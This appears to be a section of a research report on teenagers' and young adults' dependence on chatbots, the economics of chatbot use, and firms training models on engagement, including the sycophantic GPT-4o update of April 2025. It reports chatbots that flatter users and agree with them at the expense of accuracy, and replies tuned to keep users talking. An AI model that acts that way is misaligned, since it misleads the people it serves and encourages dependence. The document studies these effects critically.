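Posts by teenagers suggest that some become attached to chatbot characters and struggle to stop using them. *Romance, Relief, and Regret* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts that it attributes to users aged 13 to 17, all from a Reddit forum about Character.AI. Writers described a strong bond with a character in 43 posts, frustration at being unable to cut down in 60, and quitting and then coming back in 15. One wrote, "I've deleted the app countless times," but always reinstalled it when feeling low.

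Some of this attachment was to a particular product. Six posts described trying similar apps, and one writer regretted having to leave the character they cared about most. Other writers were upset when Character.AI deleted a favourite character or changed how it talked. This fits the idea that attachment, unlike reliance, ties people to one firm.

But in 18 posts, the teenagers said they used Character.AI less after making friends, starting a relationship or becoming busier. Attachment apparently did not stop them from cutting back when their lives changed. In another 17 posts, they said they had lost interest because the company's content filters made conversations dull, which suggests that a firm can lose young users by making its product safer.

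These figures don't show how common attachment is among teenagers. Namvarpour and colleagues found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "attach", "obsess" and "quit", which helps explain why many describe a struggle to stop. Teenagers who use the app casually, or who stopped without difficulty, have little reason to write such posts. Without a comparison group, it is also impossible to say whether Character.AI caused the problems or attracted teenagers who already had them. The ages are uncertain too, because an AI model picked out the posts that seemed to come from teenagers.

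Heavy use does not necessarily come from attachment to a companion. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who considered themselves addicted to chatbots. In 125 of them, the main attraction was an invented world in which the writer played a part. Another 86 were mainly about an emotional bond with the chatbot, and 13 were about an endless pursuit of information. Someone who spends all day writing adventures may be hard to lure away, but needier characters would not necessarily keep them longer.

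The interviews with young adults give mixed evidence on whether emotional attachment keeps users. One 20-year-old tried to leave the companion app Kindroid and went back because its characters seemed so alive. A woman who used Replika while preparing for an exam hesitated to delete it after her companion said a sad farewell, but the relationship still ended. A 24-year-old man compared apps by their features. He preferred Nomi to Replika because its pictures looked more realistic, and was then drawn to Kindroid because it allowed explicit ones.

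*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* gives another reason for doubt. It describes a trial that assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The participants had not sought a companion, so the result may not apply well to lonely people who do. But it suggests that companion apps are not particularly good at keeping the average person as a user.

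### Harm and benefit

Companions seem to help some people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that AI companions can reduce loneliness because people feel heard. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports that young adults in romantic relationships with chatbots felt better, had fewer symptoms of mental illness and learned social skills. Some became more willing to wait for a human partner who would treat them well. Yet participants also compared the relationship to a drug they could not quit and said it left them less interested in romance with people. The study again had only 16 participants, who judged the effects for themselves.

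Over a month, the average effect on wellbeing seems to be close to zero. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm chatbots put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but the benefit shrank over time. After four weeks, people who had talked to warm versions were no better or worse off emotionally or socially than those who had talked to cold ones. People who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, but the difference was 0.06 standard deviations, which is too small for most people to notice.

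*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports another four-week trial, by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The trial measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent at the end. But the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more.

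People assigned at random to discuss personal matters became slightly lonelier, but tended to be less emotionally dependent than those who could talk about anything. This fits badly with Kirk and colleagues' finding that personal conversations increase attachment, although the two trials used different measures and comparison groups. It is therefore too early to say that chatbots that encourage personal conversations always make people more dependent.

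Ordinary surveys can't easily show whether companion chatbots harm users, because lonely people may be more likely to choose them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which 90% of students who used a companion chatbot were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that sustained use predicts lower wellbeing, and links this to less contact with other people. This would be a serious harm if companions caused it, but people may also turn to a companion because they are already losing touch with their friends.

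Small average effects can hide serious harm to a few people. Some of the teenagers who wrote about Character.AI had skipped classes, given up hobbies or stopped answering friends. Others said it had comforted them when they had nobody to talk to, or given them a reason to keep going. Suddenly losing the companion could also harm a teenager who has no other support.

Almost none of this evidence comes from minors. The participants in De Freitas and colleagues' main experiments were 42 to 46 years old on average, Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, and the young people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had all been at least 18 when their relationships began. A 14-year-old with little experience of close relationships might become attached more easily than these adults did. But 14-year-olds also see other teenagers at school, and they may lose interest in a chatbot after making a new friend.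 The posts about Character.AI contain examples of both.

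## When more use raises profit and when it lowers it

The fifth premise is that dependence earns a chatbot firm more than it costs. Habit, reliance and attachment all lead people to send more messages, and the firm pays for the computing behind every reply. Whether the premise holds depends a good deal on how the firm makes money. An hour of conversation can be profitable for a firm that sells advertising and a loss for one that charges a flat fee.

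### What a reply costs

A single chatbot reply costs little to produce. Harvey (2026), in *ChatGPT's Free Ride Is Over*, estimates that ChatGPT answers a trillion questions a year at about a third of a cent each. Spread over a billion users, that is 1,000 questions and about $3.30 per person a year. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, reports that researchers Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze put the computing cost of a free user at about $5 a year.

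Both figures are rough averages. A reply late in a long conversation costs more than an early one because the model has to process all the earlier messages too. A request to write a whole program can cost hundreds of times as much as a greeting. Students on a paid plan get stronger models and higher limits, so they probably cost the firm much more than $5 a year.

### What one more message earns

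For any firm, the profit from an extra message is

*p* − *c* + *gV*,

where *p* is what the message brings in at once, *c* is its computing cost, *g* is how much it raises the chance that the user stays, and *V* is what a user who stays is worth to the firm.

Take a hypothetical student who sends 100 extra messages a month at a cost of 0.2 cents each, or $0.20 in total. If a user who renews is worth $80, the messages pay for themselves once they raise the chance of renewal by 0.25 percentage points, because 0.0025 × $80 = $0.20. Under the other ways of charging, the firm can also earn the $0.20 back immediately:

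| How the firm charges | What the 100 messages bring in at once | What would cover their cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Nothing | A renewal chance 0.25 percentage points higher |
| Advertising | Payment for ads | 20 ads that earn 1 cent each |
| Payment by use | The price of the messages | Any price above 0.2 cents a message |
| In-app purchases | A chance of a sale | One sale with a $4 profit for every 2,000 messages |

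A flat-fee firm recovers the cost of 100 extra messages if they raise a user's chance of renewing by a quarter of a percentage point, but extra messages don't affect everyone's renewal equally. A student who opens the app twice a month might have an 85% chance of renewing. If 100 more messages made the app part of this student's routine and raised the chance to 92%, the firm would spend $0.20 and gain $5.60. Another student, who sends 3,000 messages a month, might already have a 99% chance of renewing. Further use can raise that chance by at most one percentage point, which is worth $0.80, the cost of 400 messages, so the firm loses money on every extra reply after those 400.

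A firm that charges a flat fee therefore has good reason to turn light users into regular ones, but little reason to keep regular users talking for longer. It would want to encourage users to return often, a habit that Milton and colleagues found among dependent young adults.

The same reasoning applies to a free year, during which a hundred extra messages a month cost the firm $2.40 in total. If a student who goes on to pay is worth $300, as in the earlier example of student offers, those messages must raise the chance of paying by 0.8 percentage points for the firm to break even.

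### Subscribers who stay away

Gyms also charge flat fees, and they profit from members who rarely come. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a monthly contract of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average and paid over $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. On average, more than two months passed between their last visit and the end of their contract. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that people overestimate their future self-control.

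In any one month, a chatbot firm earns most from subscribers who forget about it. It can profit from a student who intends to study with the chatbot or cancel the subscription but does neither. This student underestimates their own present bias but is not dependent on the chatbot.

Over a longer period, though, a regular user may be worth more than a forgetful subscriber. Suppose forgetful subscribers pay $20 a month and cost the firm nothing, but 10% of them notice the charge each month and cancel. They stay for ten months on average and bring in $200 each in profit. If regular users pay the same but cost $5 a month to serve, and 2.5% of them cancel each month, they stay for 40 months on average and bring in $600. The forgetful subscribers would be just as profitable if only 3.3% of them cancelled each month, so a firm that made cancelling difficult could do well without encouraging anyone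 to use its product.

Usage limits protect firms from the cost of their heaviest users. In November 2026, after OpenAI corrected a billing mistake, its employee Tibo Sottiaux told subscribers that they would reach their limits 40% faster on GPT-6.2 Astra. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* points out that people who rely heavily on the model may have to buy credits or a more expensive plan. Each message within the limit costs OpenAI money, but it can charge for use beyond the limit, and the people who pay will tend to be those who find it hardest to stop. At present, they are more likely to be programmers working to a deadline than teenagers doing schoolwork.

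### ChatGPT's advertisements

OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below the answers on the free version and on Go, which costs $8 a month. Plus, Pro and the versions for businesses and universities have no ads. OpenAI said in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that during the test it would not show ads to users who had given an age under 18 or whom it predicted to be minors. It also ruled out ads near sensitive subjects such as mental health.

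The annualized revenue of ChatGPT's ad business, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*, to $1 billion by 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put it at $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. EconoTimes cautions in *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) that the shopping holiday may have inflated the $3 billion figure.

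Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, puts the company's annualized revenue at $50 billion, so even the Cyber Monday figure is only about 6% of it. OpenAI said in April that it expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside. Because the annualized rate of ad revenue was low for most of the year, the actual amount will probably be less than $1.5 billion.

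Most of the student offers described earlier are for plans without ads, but OpenAI can still show ads to students who return to the free version when their free months of Plus end. This lets it recover part of its costs from people who never subscribe. Google may not have this option yet. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes paid ads in Google's AI search and Microsoft's Copilot as of May 2026, but reports finding no official documentation of them in the Gemini app.

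### Which conversations earn money from ads

OpenAI says that in most ad campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or for results such as purchases. The length of a conversation therefore matters less than whether the user is about to buy something. Ads may still give a firm some reason to prolong conversations, because each reply is another place for an ad.

According to LLMBase's *ChatGPT Ads Analysis* (2026), WIRED magazine asked ChatGPT 500 questions and saw ads after about 20% of those that opened a new conversation, most often questions about travel. If extra messages attract ads at the same rate, 100 of them produce the 20 ads in the table above, and each ad needs to earn 1 cent. At the $1.72 a click that one large advertiser paid, one click for every 172 ads would be enough. Kaiser and Schulze calculate that a click is worth only about $0.26 to advertisers, because people who click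 on a ChatGPT ad buy much less than people who click on a Google search ad. If the price fell to that level, OpenAI would need one click for every 26 ads.

On these terms, an adult who spends an hour telling ChatGPT about being lonely earns OpenAI little or nothing from ads, while ten minutes planning a holiday may earn it a lot. OpenAI's advertising therefore does not directly reward attachment, but it could do so indirectly, because a person who confides in ChatGPT may also ask it which laptop to buy. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company uses past chats to choose ads, so frequent users also give it more information for choosing them.

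Young adults may be especially valuable for advertising. The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* says younger people are particularly likely to ask chatbots for recommendations, and predicts that advertisers will "pay handsomely" to reach them.

### Whether ads pay for free users

Kaiser and Schulze estimate that a free user brings in about $1 a year from ads and costs $5 in computing. If both rise in proportion to the number of messages, an extra message brings in only a fifth of what it costs. At the Cyber Monday rate, ads would bring in about $3 a year for each of ChatGPT's billion users, still less than the computing cost. More use by free users therefore lowers OpenAI's profit today unless it leads to a subscription later. Some groups, such as Americans who shop a lot, are presumably exceptions.

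OpenAI lets free users opt out of ads, but those who do get fewer messages a day. This fits the calculation above, because a firm that gained from every message regardless of ads would have no reason to lower the limit for users who opt out.

OpenAI says in its advertising principles, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It had made a similar commitment before it sold any ads, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting*. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought this promise would be harder to keep than OpenAI's promises about privacy and the independence of answers. For now, it should be fairly easy to keep, because longer conversations would often cost OpenAI money. Subscribers pay the same however long they chat, and free users cost more than they bring in. The promise also covers only time, so OpenAI remains free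 to aim for more return visits or renewals.

Keeping the promise would become expensive if ads earned more. OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply about $40 a year per free user, according to Kaiser and Schulze. If computing still cost $5 a year per user, an extra message would bring in eight times its cost. The prospect of higher revenue also gives OpenAI a reason to keep unprofitable users now, such as a 14-year-old who sees no ads today but will be 18 in 2030. At a loss of $4 a year, keeping a free user from 2026 to 2029 would cost $16, and a single year at the projected rate would bring in $35 after computing costs.

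OpenAI may struggle to earn more from each message without driving people away. Kaiser and Schulze studied 1,898 online shops, comparing countries where ChatGPT had ads with European Union countries, where it did not yet have them. When the ads arrived, the number of visitors reaching shops through ChatGPT's unpaid links fell by an estimated 6% to 8%. People may have used ChatGPT less, or they may have clicked on ads instead of unpaid links. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust.

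OpenAI is under considerable pressure to earn more. Its revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion. In 2026 it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, according to The Daily Upside. The Next Web reported that November that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The loss includes the cost of developing new models, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT loses money on its users. But it does give OpenAI more reason to weaken a promise that limits its revenue.

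### Character.AI

Long, emotional conversations are not enough to make a chatbot firm profitable. Character.AI did not do well, even though its users, many of them teenagers, could talk for hours to characters that other users had created. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license the company's technology, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026).

That same year Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the characters. Several families sued, alleging that the app had led their children to harm or kill themselves. In late 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, and in early 2026 it settled some of the lawsuits. On 12 October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganization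 or sale.

The sale caused a dispute because the company's main assets included its users' chats. Forty-two attorneys general tried to block it in November. They said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). In December the company selected a bid of over $32 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the sale excludes the accounts of users under 18. The court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

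In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), Character.AI blamed its failure on high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company described its users as numerous and engaged, but it could not bring in enough cash to continue.

Computing may have been a large part of the costs. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) stresses that a companion app's computing bill rises with every conversation. At the 0.2 cents a message assumed above, a subscriber who paid $9.99 a month and sent more than about 166 messages a day would cost more to serve than they paid. A user who stays up all night with a character can easily send that many. Character.AI may have paid less per message, but free users brought in no fee.

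Character.ai also failed to earn enough from its users' enthusiasm. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company made its product worse and still used up cash quickly. His title goes too far, since one companion app's failure is weak evidence about firms that sell AI to businesses. But if users were as attached as their long sessions suggest, more of them might have been willing to pay.

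Legal trouble added costs and also reduced revenue. PostToday (2026), a Thai news site, attributes part of the app's loss of popularity to the lawsuits and the restrictions on users. If minors held a tenth of the accounts, as figures from the attorneys general suggest, the restrictions alone would not have ruined the company. But minors' real share may have been higher, because children can lie about their age, and they may have used the app more than adults.

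The sale price offers some evidence about which problem mattered most. Bankruptcy sales usually free the buyer from claims over the seller's past conduct, so if lawsuits had been the only serious problem, a buyer should have paid a high price. The winning bid comes to about $1.70 for each of the 19 million or so American accounts that belong to adults, and it also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models. Many accounts are probably inactive, but even if only one in 20 were in use, the price would be about $34 per active user, less than four months of subscription fees. The buyer evidently does not expect large profits from the average user, although fear of new lawsuits and stricter laws may also have lowered the bid.

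But the users still have value. The buyer first offered $10 million and ended up paying more than three times as much, and a rival bidder is ready to take over if the sale falls through. The company has also promised that adult users will keep their characters and chat histories. A new owner with lower computing costs might make money from users attached to those characters, especially if a small minority of them provides most of the revenue.

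Attachment may be more profitable for a general-purpose assistant than for a companion app. Character.AI had to cover its costs largely from people who came for the characters. ChatGPT can earn money from the same person using it for coursework, work and shopping, so a little extra warmth would earn back its cost if it made that person slightly less likely to leave.

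## Training and testing chatbots on approval and return visits

A firm can test whether a slightly warmer chatbot keeps people coming back by giving it to some users and counting how many return. Chai Research and Meta have published results from such tests, and OpenAI employees have described another to reporters. Most of this evidence covers users in general, so it shows how firms treat return visits but not how they treat teenagers in particular.

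### How users' reactions shape a chatbot

Companies can train chatbots on users' reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company has a model write replies to many prompts, then scores them with several "reward signals", such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. Training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of reply that score well. One possible signal is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down users can give a reply. If people give more thumbs-up to replies that praise them, the model will learn to praise users, even if nobody at the company wanted it to.

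Companies also use people's reactions to choose which version of a chatbot to release. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions and compares the results. OpenAI looks at users' ratings, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use the product. A company that always releases the version with the most return visits will gradually move towards whatever brings people back, which could be better answers but could also be habit or attachment.

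### Companion chatbots at Chai and Meta

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from Chai Research, which makes the companion app Chai. The company used records of past conversations to train a small model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. The chatbot then wrote four possible replies to each message, and the small model picked the one to send. In tests, conversations became up to 70% longer.

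The researchers also compared three versions of the small model for 30 days, each with a different group of new users. The first predicted whether the user would keep talking, the second whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another, and the third whether both would happen.

| What the small model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
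|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative to a chatbot without the small model, so a 30% increase could mean that 13 users in 100 remained instead of 10. Choosing replies that users accepted hardly lengthened conversations, but it kept about twice as many extra users as choosing replies that prolonged conversations. A firm that makes money from retention would therefore gain more by avoiding bad replies than by prolonging conversations. However, users may accept a reply because it is well written or because it flatters them, so the result does not show that better quality kept them.

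*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar pattern among users of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. Those with the longest conversations came back less often than average, and those who came back most often had shorter conversations. This is only a correlation, and people who talk for hours may differ in other ways from those who visit every day.

Meta has since used engagement to train chatbots on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It describes them as "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Paid reviewers judged which of two replies was more engaging, and Meta trained the model to produce more replies like the ones they chose. Meta also selected training examples using predictions of whether a user would continue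 the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.

Meta tested eight versions of its chatbot characters on the public between 2024 and 2025, each for seven days. Seven of them increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them when they did.

The eighth model failed because Meta had trained it too hard to get high scores from a second model that rated its replies. The second model rated the new replies higher about 71% of the time on prompts from real users, but people used the characters 2.9% less. Meta now tries to keep the share of replies rated higher below 65%. It set this limit because engagement had fallen, not because it had found that users were becoming dependent.

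Chai and Meta clearly act on an incentive to increase use, but this doesn't prove that they make users dependent. Meta's model also improved at following instructions during the project, from 59% of the time to 85%, which would give people a good reason to use it more. Seven days is also too short to show whether a habit or an attachment lasts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case at a maker of general-purpose assistants is an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. In their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the case from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

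In early 2023, OpenAI began to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, recalls that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about research. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

Engineers prepared many candidates for that month's update and tested the most promising ones on some users. The winner was a version that staff called HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

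HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought the new version was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained that it was sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

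OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the second, published on 2 May, it said the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had not required models to pass a sycophancy test before release. It admitted that it had made "the wrong call" in putting good A/B test results ahead of its testers' doubts.

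Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly raise sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

According to both accounts, OpenAI trusted data on what users liked over staff who thought the product had become worse. Neither account suggests that OpenAI planned to make users dependent, but a firm that makes decisions this way might increase dependence without meaning to.

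The practice also predated HH. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a post on ziyunli's personal blog, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices were not noticeably better at science or reasoning, so users apparently liked something about the model other than its intelligence. Some staff warned that relying too much on the choices could make the model unsafe.

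Users mocked the update's flattery and OpenAI withdrew it within days, which shows that embarrassment can quickly outweigh good test results. But the version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates, which included the restored one, had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding, and it remained the default for months.

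### Does flattery bring people back?

OpenAI has not published how much more often people returned to HH, so estimates of the effect's size have to come from experiments. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 AI models approved of what users had done 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply.

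In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose chatbot took their side:

- were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions;
- trusted it 8% to 9% more;
- felt 25% more strongly that they had been right;
- were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

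In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

However, the experiment with real conflicts exaggerates the advantage of flattery because it had no neutral chatbot for comparison. The critical chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Many people would rather return to a flattering chatbot than to one this harsh. The experiment also measured what people said they would do, not whether they came back.

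*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people in total. The longest study randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask their friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. In another of the studies, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood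 them best or found it easiest to talk to.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that people liked a chatbot less when it was made more flattering than usual. Their 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments, charitable giving and public policy, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary version already offered more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. Participants found a version instructed to be more sycophantic less useful and less enjoyable, and they were somewhat less willing to use it again. Their answers about using it again could affect which help they got later, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

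These results are compatible if people like some flattery but not too much, and if they want more of it when talking about a quarrel than about an investment. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that moderate warmth created the most attachment. A firm that wants return visits would therefore have reason to make its chatbot somewhat agreeable, but not to go as far as HH. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy, so competition does not seem to be making the problem steadily worse. None of these experiments included minors.

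### A less flattering model and a growth target

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, validated users less and challenged delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media tested both models and found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems. The change is evidence that OpenAI does not always choose what users like most. But some users found GPT-5 cold and protested, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

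In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people who could see it, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

A firm can increase its daily users by finding new users or by getting existing ones to return more often. Suppose that 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, on two days each on average. About 229 million would then use it on a typical day. To raise that number by 5%, OpenAI could attract 40 million more weekly users who use it just as often. It could also persuade existing users to come on 2.1 days a week instead of 2, which might take only a slightly stronger habit.

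Answering faster can by itself increase use. At Chai, an extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. In December 2025 OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. He also told staff to delay work on advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), so OpenAI was evidently willing to put off new revenue to make ChatGPT more attractive.

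According to The Decoder's summary of a more troubling report by The Information, engagement metrics were starting to take priority in the last stage of training, with the aim of getting people to log in daily instead of weekly or monthly. The Decoder attributes ChatGPT's tendency to end answers with several suggestions for what to ask next to this shift. Some OpenAI employees reportedly objected. If the report is accurate, OpenAI was again training its model for return visits a few months after promising to rely less on short-term approval.

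OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, again despite protests. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune put at about 100,000 people. If the percentage refers to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, the number would be 800,000. If all of these users had paid $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $24 million to $192 million a year, or 0.2% to 1.5% of its 2025 revenue.

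OpenAI gave up some of its most attached users, but they were worth little to it compared with the rest. It also tried to keep them by letting users of the newer models choose a "friendly" style and adjust the chatbot's warmth. An adult who chooses warmth knows more about what they are getting than someone whose chatbot becomes warmer in an update, although the effect on attachment may be the same.

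### Useful or habit-forming?

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI defends its interest in return visits. The company tracks how often people come back and treats frequent visits as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. It also says that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked.

The point about time is reasonable, since a student who gets a clear explanation in five minutes is better off than one who needs an hour. But return visits alone don't show that a chatbot is useful. A student might come back every day because it explains chemistry well, because opening it has become automatic, or because they can no longer start an essay without it.

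OpenAI could separate these explanations by showing a single feature, such as the suggestions at the end of answers, to a random half of users for three months and hiding it from the rest. Suppose the first group returned on 12 days a month and the second on 11. OpenAI would then let everyone try both versions and choose one for the following month. If most people kept the suggestions, the extra day was probably useful to them. If most switched them off, the feature had been making people use ChatGPT more than they wanted to. Similarly, Allcott and colleagues found that many social media users chose limits on their own use.

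The company could also remove the suggestions for everyone and keep counting return visits. If the group that had seen the suggestions still returned more often, the feature had created a habit, though not necessarily a bad one.

Asking users what they want would still miss harm that they do not notice. The Turkish students who learned less with an ordinary chatbot did not realise it, and they might have chosen to keep it. For schoolwork, a firm would also need to test what students can do without AI. More return visits would be a good sign if unaided exam results also rose, but if those results fell, students would be coming to rely on the chatbot.

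### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's strongest evidence that it does not simply maximise dependence is its version of ChatGPT for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company automatically moves users to this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18.

Some of its features address reliance. Study Mode asks guiding questions and takes students through a problem step by step. When a teenager seems to want a shortcut on an assignment, a homework reminder directs them to Study Mode. Teenagers or their parents can also set Study Hours, when Study Mode is on by default. Bastani and colleagues' trial gives some reason to expect this to work, since students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did about as well in the exam as those without AI. But a student who just wants the answer can get it from another chatbot.

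Other features address attachment and heavy use. ChatGPT must not use romantic language with teenagers or encourage emotional dependence. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) adds that it must not call itself a friend. Teenagers get break reminders more often than adults, along with a message that they do not have to reply straight away. Families can set quiet hours, when the chatbot is unavailable.

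A model may not follow a written rule. OpenAI's guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy when the company released HH. The age-estimation software will also make mistakes, and a 16-year-old it classifies as an adult will get the adult version.

Anthropic requires users of Claude to be at least 18. This probably costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. Google lets teenagers use Gemini and in 2025 began to open it to children under 13 through parent-managed accounts. Meta lets teenagers use its general assistant, but announced in January 2026 that it would suspend their access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls. Nie and colleagues had trained those characters for engagement.

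OpenAI may have made the teen version out of concern for young users. Restricting the chatbot's warmth makes users somewhat less attached to it. The company also introduced break reminders for all users on 4 August 2025, before the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide, sued it later that month. But the HH episode had already damaged OpenAI's reputation before it introduced the reminders.

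Lawsuits and the prospect of new laws are another likely motive. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025. It has been much stricter with teenagers under 18 than with adults, who can make ChatGPT friendlier. Concern about legal risk could explain this difference, but so could a belief that adults should decide for themselves.

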